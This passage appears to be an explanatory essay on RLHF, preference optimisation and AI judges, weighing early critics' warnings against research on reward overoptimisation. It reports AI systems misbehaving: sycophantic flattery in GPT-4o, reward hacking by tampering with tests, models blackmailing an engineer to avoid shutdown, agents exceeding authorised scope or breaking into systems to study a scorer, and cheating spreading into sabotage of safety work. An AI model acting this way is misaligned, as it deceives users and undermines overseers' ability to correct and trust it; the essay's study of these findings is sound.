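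OpenAI used nearly the same recipe for ChatGPT later that year. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the separate reward model is optional. If a model has reached the ideal result in the formula above, the formula can be solved for the reward. The reward for an answer is *β* times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability, plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. If *β* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the model implies that people prefer A with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. Training can therefore adjust the model directly until its implied preferences match people's choices. In the paper's tests, this method did at least as well as the usual one and was much simpler.

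### Written principles and AI judges

Collecting human rankings is slow and expensive, and the rankings don't record people's reasons. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced some of this human feedback with a short list of principles in English. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. An AI model then used a principle to choose the better answer from each pair. Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

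In January 2026, Anthropic published a very different constitution, a long document addressed mainly to its model, Claude. It gives reasons for most of its guidance and includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

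OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, which it first published in 2024 and revised several times in 2025. It ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of companies that build products on the model, and those companies' instructions above the user's. OpenAI originally meant it as a guide for the people who produce its training data. OpenAI also trains models on the text of its safety policies, using a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which an AI judge that can read the relevant policy scores the models' answers.

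This is close to what Loosemore and the other hopeful writers imagined, since the makers now describe good behaviour in ordinary language to a machine that can read it. Written principles can also fill gaps like the one in the earlier eighteen-factor case. But the makers turn the description into examples and scores and train the model on those, rather than relying on it to adopt the description because it has understood it.

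An AI judge's mistakes are also more consistent than those of a group of people. Forty contractors will misread an instruction in different ways, and some of their errors will cancel out. A single AI judge that misreads it will make the same mistake in every comparison, and an agent trained against that judge can learn to exploit the mistake.

### Hibbard's machine, part by part

Hibbard's designs had most of the parts of this pipeline, although he connected some of them differently.

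| Part | Hibbard, 2001 | Hibbard, 2004 | RLHF, as in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Faces, voices and body language | The same, plus agreement with the machine's classifications | Example answers and deliberate rankings |
| What the learned component judges | Whether people are happy | Whether people are happy | Which answer labellers would prefer |
| Whether it keeps learning | No, engineers hard-wire it | Yes, continuously | In rounds, if the makers collect new rankings |
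| What earns reward | Human happiness, now and predicted | Human happiness | One answer's score, less a penalty for drifting |
| Whose reactions count | Everyone's | Everyone's, with the dead at the lowest score | Those of about 40 contractors |
| What the agent knows before it earns any reward | Not specified | Some built-in biases | What it learned from a vast amount of text |
| Reward after release | Yes | Yes | No |

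The 2004 design is closer to RLHF because its recogniser keeps learning while the agent works, as the reward model did in the 2017 experiments. Hibbard did not say how to fit the recogniser to human judgments or how to keep the agent near ordinary behaviour. Most of the engineering after 2017 went into those two problems.

One approach learns from smiles, which are reactions that a machine can produce by wiring a face into position. The other learns from rankings, which are labellers' considered judgments of something they have read. Rankings are harder to fake, but they cost more and depend on what labellers can notice, as the example of the hand in front of the camera showed.

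RLHF, at least in its original form, also avoids the circularity that would have let a fake programmer teach Hibbard's 2004 recogniser. OpenAI chose its forty contractors itself, and nothing InstructGPT wrote could add another. When an AI judge supplies the rankings, some of the circularity returns, because the judge's standard for a good answer helps train the next model, which may become the next judge. People have to check that standard against something other than the judge's own judgments.

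Hibbard's reward also covered the whole world, so his machine could raise it by changing anything the recogniser observed, including people. InstructGPT's reward covered one piece of text at a time, so it is closer to TAMER and Christiano's approval-directed agent than to a happiness maximiser. A chatbot that rewired a labeller's brain would gain nothing unless that answer was scored afterwards. This protection weakens when companies train agents on long tasks with many actions, because an early action can affect how the judge scores the result.

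Finally, Hibbard's machine would have gone on seeking reward for as long as it ran, whereas InstructGPT received reward only during training and had fixed parameters when people used it. Yudkowsky could predict what Hibbard's machine would do by asking what would maximise the recogniser's output, because that was the machine's goal. Training with the reward model explains an RLHF network's present habits, but the reward model may be a poor guide to what the network will do in a new situation. Leike and colleagues called the difference between the reward model and the reward that an agent seems to be pursuing the "reward-result gap", and warned that it could appear even when the reward model was right.

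## Have models trained with RLHF failed in the ways the early critics described?

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that could rearrange molecules, and nobody has built one. But his critique also depends on claims about learning that people can test on much weaker systems:

1. A judge learned from human examples will depart from what people intended when it meets unfamiliar cases.
2. A system trained against that judge will pursue the signal, such as a smile or a high rating, even where it no longer shows what it was meant to show.
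3. The failure will appear only once the system has gained power.
4. Making the system more intelligent will not cure it.

Since 2022 researchers have collected evidence on all four, mostly from chatbots trained with RLHF or with similar methods that use AI judges.

### Does a learned judge go wrong on unfamiliar cases?

Models trained with RLHF usually sort the cases in Yudkowsky's own example as people do, though he doubted that a machine would. A current chatbot that accepts images can tell a photograph of a smiling child from a yellow smiley. If asked whether a galaxy full of microscopic smileys would contain any happy people, it will answer no.

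Learned judges can also handle subtler distinctions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade whether chatbots had agreed with a user when they should have objected. The grader matched the verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of 99 hand-picked cases that it hadn't seen.

However, that grader only had to mark answers that other models had already written. Judging is harder in RLHF, because training moves the model towards whatever the judge scores highest, which may include answers unlike any that people compared.

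Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against one of these smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

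In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-*n*, this formula fitted the results:

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2. The true score then peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 takes far more work and lowers the score to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

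Simple random error can't explain the fall. If a judge's errors were random and varied as much as real quality does, an answer that scored 4 points above average would typically be 2 points better. Pushing up the score would still improve the answers, but only by half as much as the scores suggested. So either the errors didn't follow this simple pattern, or strong optimisation found answers whose scores no longer tracked quality.

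Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the drift allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that allowing drift much beyond log *M* risks over-optimising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that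 methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, have the same problem and follow much the same law.

Gao's and Aouad's experiments used a model fitted to preferences as the standard of truth. They show that a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's, but not where the larger model's scores diverge from people's judgments.

Anthropic ran into that second problem. In 2025 it reported that, in fictional scenarios where models acted on their own using software tools, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 with about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. When an AI judge with specific instructions filtered the examples, the rate of bad behaviour fell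 only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poorly calibrated on such situations. Nearly all of Claude's harmlessness training at the time had come from ordinary chats.

### Do systems pursue approval or what it stands for?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

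OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

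A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not why. People often like an answer because it helped them, but they also like being told they are right.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the trial and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because it measured how much users liked the answers, and the training had rewarded answers that users liked. The users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, much as tiny smiles outweigh the programmers' frowns in Yudkowsky's story. OpenAI started to restore the old version three days after the rollout finished, and the restoration took about a day.

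Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 chatbots with human advisers and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. In all of these posts, readers had voted that the writer was at fault, but the chatbots said the writer wasn't at fault 51% of the time.

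Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed users' actions or didn't. After eight rounds of conversation, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

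So people approved of responses that didn't benefit them, as the critics had predicted. This case is more awkward than the molecular smileys because the approval was sincere, so checking that a real person gave the rating wouldn't help.

It is harder to say how common sycophancy is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier results, including that models gave up their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time and agreed with users' false claims 63.7% of the time, but these rates are for different behaviours and can't be compared. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise researchers for not checking how people perceive the answers. The live experiment did ask people about quality and trust.

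### How much comes from human feedback?

A model that agrees with someone who is right isn't being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore took account of whether the user's claim was valid when they looked for a bias towards agreement in three sets of human preferences:

| Data | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
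| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the requests were their own | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People did favor agreeable answers, but only slightly, and often when agreement was appropriate. The three datasets differ most on false claims about moral or personal matters, where the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

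Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest a reason to expect such differences. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because people with a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. Chatbot Arena collects judgments this way, as did ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the three datasets also differ in other ways, and over all claims HH-RLHF shows a larger bias than Chatbot Arena, so the comparison only weakly supports the conjecture.

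Training can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always earn one point more reward than corrections. If each point multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.72, ideal training raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and training twice as strong raises it to about 65%. If corrections earn the extra point instead, the original training lowers agreement to about 8%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would still be below 3% after training that rewarded agreement at the original strength, so this bias has much less effect on a model that is confident of its facts.

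Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several fresh answers (best-of-*n*) made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. RLHF therefore made sycophancy worse in a substantial minority of cases.

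### Failures that come from automated graders

Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as some support for replacing human feedback with written rules or AI judges, which might avoid people's biases. But an AI judge can also favor sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 attractive qualities, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

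For each quality, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with a rubric that favoured it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts and the second on 36.93%, compared with 37.89% for training with a neutral judge. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10. But the researchers had searched for qualities likely to have this effect. With 20 qualities picked at random, the differences went both ways. The experiment shows how rewarding a quality that sounds good can also reward inappropriate agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

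Some sycophancy also depends on the text that comes before the question. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user there raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, averaged over 14 models. Even a long conversation with a different person raised it by about 2 points, but a long series of maths and science questions slightly lowered it.

In other cases, a program does the grading, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A model learning to code may be rewarded whenever its code passes some tests, which it can sometimes do by tampering with the tests or by returning the expected answers without doing the calculation. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer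 worked. This is closer than flattery to what the critics described, because a chatbot may flatter people out of habit, but an agent that seeks out its scorer seems to treat the score as a goal.

### Did the failures wait until the systems had power?

Most models trained with RLHF have not failed in the ways the early critics described. GPT-4o flattered people, but OpenAI had full control of it at the time. The robot hand that fooled its judges in 2017 existed only in simulation. People noticed and fixed both failures, as Hibbard's 2004 design required.

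However, new abilities do expose new failures. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on chats was enough when people mainly chatted with it, but not once it could act through software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which included plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the harmlessness training reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tasks didn't require the tools.

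Training can also hide a failure. When Anthropic trained models on scenarios that resembled its tests, the models did better on those tests but not on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after this sort of training, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples. The story of the tank detector, which may be a legend, describes a similar failure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this approach makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

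Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case, the company caught the failure before release. Yudkowsky worried most about a system too strong to correct, and none of these cases involved one.

### Does more intelligence cure the problem?

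Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger language model would exploit a reward model's errors more than a smaller one. They optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The true score peaked at almost the same amount of drift from the starting model for both. The gap between the predicted and true scores was also almost the same, so the larger model exploited the errors about as much as the smaller one did. It gained less from the training because it started out better. The result is mildly reassuring, because more capable models might be expected to exploit errors more, but two sizes of a 2022 model are limited evidence.

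A larger reward model did help. This partly supports Hibbard, who expected the recogniser to improve along with the rest of the machine. The benefit depends on improving the reward model as well as the system it scores.

Several earlier studies found that larger models were more sycophantic. Anthropic's more capable model, Claude Opus 4, was also more prone than Claude Sonnet 4 to misbehave in the blackmail scenarios and similar ones.

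Results from more recent models are mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, without any information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a description of the user raised the rate by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, a much more capable model. Greater capability may explain part of the difference, since a model has to recognise a mistake before it can correct it, but recognising a mistake doesn't guarantee that the model will correct it. The companies also trained these models differently, and Anthropic attributes the better conduct of its recent models to changes in training.

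### When one bad habit spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained chatbots to write computer code with security flaws. The chatbots then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and some said they were Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Anthropic reported something similar in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging AI safety work. The other misbehavior was much less common when the training instructions allowed cheating in that setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer seemed to learn that it was the sort of AI that does forbidden things.

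Later experiments support the idea that training changes a character as well as a skill. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how often a model shows a bad behaviour in one area predicts how often it shows it in another. For any two areas, roughly the same linear relationship held across model families and sizes. When the researchers changed only the model's last three layers, it could learn the behaviour in one area without the unsafe behaviour spreading. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model to cheat while it played a character, such as a playful mentor. The cheating spread much further if the researchers had first made the character more like the model's usual self.

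These results raise the possibility that good habits go together as bad ones seem to, so that training a model to behave well in some ways would make it more likely to behave well in others. This would weaken the argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that a safe wish has to contain an entire human morality. In Arbital's example of the eighteen factors, a learner that had seen only seventeen of them vary might still get the last one right because it had learned that they go together.

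Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the finding a minor positive update and expect weak AIs to be more useful because of it. But they give two reasons for doubting that it matters for superintelligence.

First, they doubt that the "goodness" a model has learned matches actual goodness. The model may, for instance, put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. They cite Llama 2, an older chatbot that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A superintelligence that optimized hard for such a flawed concept would probably produce something bad.

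Second, a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't guide its behavior. Light training can make a model profess virtue or, with slight changes, vice. ChatGPT, for example, would reportedly say that people with psychosis should not be encouraged in their delusions, and then encourage them.

The experiments support the second argument better than the first. The same link that could pull a model towards good conduct let a few examples of flawed code pull it towards bad conduct, so these models' good behaviour isn't very firmly fixed. The first argument is a prediction about much stronger optimisation. Gao's curves make it plausible, since a learned measure of quality did fail when researchers optimised against it hard enough. But later training can correct a fault like squeamishness about fish.

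### Training on descriptions of good conduct

If models learn a character from the text they are trained on, developers could improve that character by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added documents about AIs to a model's original training data. The model behaved worse when the documents described badly behaved AIs and better when they described well-behaved ones. These effects remained after later training on chats. Adding the documents only during the last 10% of the original training gave most of the benefit.

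OpenAI then tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and published the results in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that did the right thing, another on the same number about AIs that did the wrong thing, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

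On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the first copy best and the second worst. On more realistic chat tests, the first two scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. The copies showed no clear difference on tasks where the model acted as an agent. In one chat test about concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model.

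Anthropic had better results with documents about its own model. Kutasov and colleagues used texts about Claude's constitution and fiction about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Neither kind of text resembled the test, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also concluded that documents were an especially effective way to teach a model compassion, although the cost of full training prevented a clean comparison with chat examples.

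Anthropic has also compared training on documents, on examples, and on both. Its researchers trained two open models on documents explaining a specification of good behaviour, then on conversations that followed the specification. The rate of misbehaviour in agent scenarios fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on only the documents or only the conversations reduced misbehaviour much less. This may partly explain OpenAI's result, since its model wasn't trained on examples of good conduct after the documents. OpenAI's documents were also about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described the character the model was supposed to have.

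Giving reasons also seems to matter. In the attempt to train Claude not to blackmail, examples in which the assistant only declined reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with far less text by using conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Those conversations also improved the model's behaviour on other tests, unlike the training that imitated the test.

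Training on a written description of good conduct changed behaviour in some experiments but not in others. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it, and OpenAI says such documents might only make models better at noticing when they are being tested.

### The four claims and the evidence

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A learned judge departs from human intent on unfamiliar cases | True quality fell under strong optimisation, and Anthropic's preference model did badly on agent scenarios. But models sort smiles from smileys, and a grader matched experts on 93% of hand-picked cases | Right when a system optimises hard against the judge. Wrong so far about smileys |
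| The system pursues the signal and not the thing signalled | GPT-4o flattered users after training on their ratings, and people rated flattering chatbots higher. Other models cheated on coding tests. But human preferences lean only slightly towards agreement, and most models usually do what users mean | Partly right. Human approval adds a modest push towards flattery, and automated scores invite more deliberate-looking cheating |
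| Failures appear only when the system gains power | Many appeared in weak systems, and people corrected them. New abilities exposed others, and training on test-like cases hid some | Wrong as stated, though good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to the next. Nobody has tested it on a system too strong to correct |
| More intelligence does not cure the failures | Larger models were often more sycophantic and exploited a reward model about as much as smaller ones. Larger reward models helped, and some recent models do very well | Right so far about intelligence alone. Better judges and better training have helped |

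## Did language models that understand human values refute the early critics?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer most everyday moral questions much as a sensible person would. It usually did what people meant even when they worded a request badly. Many readers took this as evidence against Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, whose best-known stories feature machines with no common sense. The MIRI researchers replied that they had never doubted a machine could understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

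Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this reply missed the real complaint.

### A predictor, a judge and a motive

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that it always expected making one care to be an additional difficulty. But he says MIRI also thought it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He says GPT-4 came close to being such a function.

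The dispute therefore involves three different things:

- A *predictor* can work out what people would say about an outcome.
- A *judge* will tell you, when you ask, how good an outcome is by human standards.
- A *motivated system* chooses what to do on the basis of those judgments.

Barnett distinguishes a model that can predict human value judgments from one that gives good judgments when asked, because a machine that understands us might lie or stay silent. A con man, for example, can often predict what his victims would object to, but he is a bad source of advice. Good judgment also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since an expert on ethics can still cheat on her taxes. GPT-4 provides value judgments on request, so Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use the answers as a "human value function".

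He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also accepted that a judge only as good as a human might fail when something much smarter optimised against it. He thought a plan of this kind had a more than 50% chance of working for AI of roughly human ability.

### What the early texts say

Most of the early texts touch on more than one of the three:

| Text | Predictor | Judge | Motive |
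|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | The Outcome Pump isn't one | A safe wish must contain all the wisher's judgments | Yudkowsky's 2024 note says this was the point |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | A superintelligence can tell smileys from people | Labelled examples don't settle the new cases | The machine pursues whatever its recogniser rewards |
| Dewey, 2011 | Taken for granted | Left for others to specify | Built into the formula |
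| Bensinger, 2013 | The finished machine will be one | The programmers have none when they write the goal | The machine pursues what they wrote |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A superintelligence may know what we meant | Nobody can define happiness in code | The machine pursues the code |
| Loosemore, 2014 | Any dangerous machine must be one | Checking code compares plans with what people said | Motives run on the same machinery as thought |
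| Soares, 2015 | Granted | Most of the paper | A learner may disable its own training |

Barnett's best evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares discussed a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cares about. Soares thought the critical work lay mostly in two separate jobs, designing a good way for a machine to learn values (the judge) and making sure that it then pursued what it had learned (the motive).

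Barnett also quotes an Arbital page that he assumes Yudkowsky wrote. According to the page, we would ideally want a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", and having one would probably solve the whole problem.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda partly supports both sides. It says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because it must also be built to pursue them. It also says that writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposes that machines learn them from data.

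Barnett points out that Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* warns about a machine that follows its programmed goal too exactly, regardless of what the programmers intended. On this reading, a better goal would have produced a better genie, so a good judge would have been valuable. The essay supports this reading, though its title suggests a genie that understands your instruction and ignores it. One commenter complained that the title was therefore misleading, and that the argument applied only to goals written by hand.

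MIRI's researchers treated the judge as a hard problem, though never as the only one. There was also some doubt about the predictor, although both sides agree that nobody doubted it. Arbital's entry on the word "right" argued that a powerful AI could become fluent in language and still draw the boundary of that word in the wrong place.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He said readers had misunderstood why the complexity of wishes matters. In his view, getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and it becomes harder and more dangerous with human wishes because they require transferring a great deal of information instead of a single bit.

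He compared GPT-4's predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings if anyone could build it, but better bearings shouldn't make you much more hopeful that anyone can.

Barnett answered that he had explicitly said MIRI did *not* expect superintelligences to misunderstand people. His complaint is fair, because Yudkowsky's reply divides the problem into prediction and preference and has no separate category for the judge. After Barnett restated the point, Bensinger said he understood it better, but did not think MIRI had ever considered such a judge an important part of the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the Arbital page, unless "in all its glory" means a standard far above ordinary human judgment.

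A commenter on MIRI's side returned to Bensinger's 2013 argument that reality corrects a machine's reasoning but not its goals. The commenter wrote that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, but a machine that doesn't care about people can still predict eclipses. A machine that has acquired half of human values is also under no pressure to acquire the rest.

A sceptic replied that trainers can penalise a machine's moral mistakes. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, the machine is penalised for indecent behaviour just as it is for getting an eclipse wrong. If it learns never to lie, it will be marked down when it refuses to lie to Nazis, and so it will learn a more precise rule.

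The sceptic is right about any behaviour that trainers can see and judge, but the defender had in mind two cases that this doesn't cover. A machine with some other goal might behave well because it has worked out that its trainers want it to, which would give them nothing to correct. Trainers also couldn't penalise a machine for destroying the world, because they would not survive.

### A prediction that MIRI got wrong

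Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans at general science. He wrote that this changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky also said that they had not expected GPT-4. A commenter recalled an old exchange in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

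Soares conceded that one argument that AI won't share our values doesn't apply to language models. The argument was that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, for example because it started as a simple program with very little exposure to people.

Bensinger denied that any of this made alignment look easy. He said people could draw that conclusion only if they had believed alignment looked hard largely because machines were bad at language, and that nobody at MIRI had believed that.

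Bensinger's 2013 argument about timing assumed that a seed AI gets its goal before it can understand what its programmers mean by "good". The argument depends on this assumption even if he never thought of it as a large part of the problem. A network trained on much of the web before it is trained to be helpful does understand what they mean, at least roughly, so the argument fails for systems built this way. His more general warning that a machine will pursue the goal it actually has still stands.

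One commenter on MIRI's side of the thread also called the rise of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because nobody understands what happens inside the networks. The commenter saw the central role of language models as a small update in the other direction, since developers might find a way to make a machine think in readable sentences.

### Dialling a stranger

Another reader tried to summarize Barnett's argument as the claim that human values may be complicated, but you can now point to them with a very short program that calls GPT and asks what is good.

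Critics replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That program is also short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Calling a moral philosopher, or Paul Christiano, wouldn't either. People with sound moral judgment have always existed, so the critics asked what a machine with the same judgment adds.

One advantage of using a model as a judge is scale. A person who needs five seconds to compare two answers could make 5,760 comparisons in an eight-hour day, so a million would take about 174 days. A model can make them in far less time, which is why AI companies already use AI judges in training. This makes good judgment much easier to supply, but no better than the person's.

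The more important answer is that a developer can consult the stranger's idea of goodness but can't build a machine out of it, because it is in the stranger's head. A commenter who disliked the phone analogy contrasted two ways of making a powerful AI. In the older picture, engineers build the AI from parts that reason well but know nothing about human values, and it works those values out only after it is running. In the newer one, the parts already contain the concepts, so training can connect them to what the machine does. The commenter thought the newer way was more like having an adviser plugged into your brain who knows everything you know and follows each step of your thinking.

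### Pointing at a concept

Seth Herd's *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) developed this idea in response to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In a public debate, she had discussed an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She said it was a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than us in every respect that still couldn't understand why we had asked. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, a name that seems to be Loosemore's.

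Herd thinks Mitchell is wrong that understanding human values will make an AI obey them, but right that it should help. He argues that early writers ignored this benefit because they expected AI to improve suddenly and unpredictably. If a machine might surpass its makers at any moment, they have to give it a goal before it learns anything, so the goal can't make use of what it will learn. Deep networks have turned out to learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level, so developers can pause training when the system already knows a good deal about human values but is still too weak to resist, and set its goal then.

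He gives three ways to do it:

1. In RLHF, a modest number of human judgments goes a long way, because the network already has the relevant concepts and the judgments only have to pick them out. Herd doesn't think this is enough by itself.
2. Developers can build an agent around a language model and give it goals in plain English, including goals about how to treat people.
3. In a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes, the AI has a "critic", a component that scores its thoughts and so steers its decisions. Developers get the AI to think about human flourishing, see which of its internal units become active, and adjust the critic to score those units highly.

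The third plan closely resembles Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser, except that its concept is learned from human writing rather than from faces. It also shares part of the recogniser's problem, because a planner that seeks whatever most strongly activates its concept of flourishing may find something odd that activates it more strongly than flourishing does. Herd says these methods would produce only a loose alignment, and that nobody has shown it would last through further learning. In Anthropic's later experiments, documents about Claude's constitution made blackmail much rarer but did not eliminate it, which fits Herd's description fairly well.

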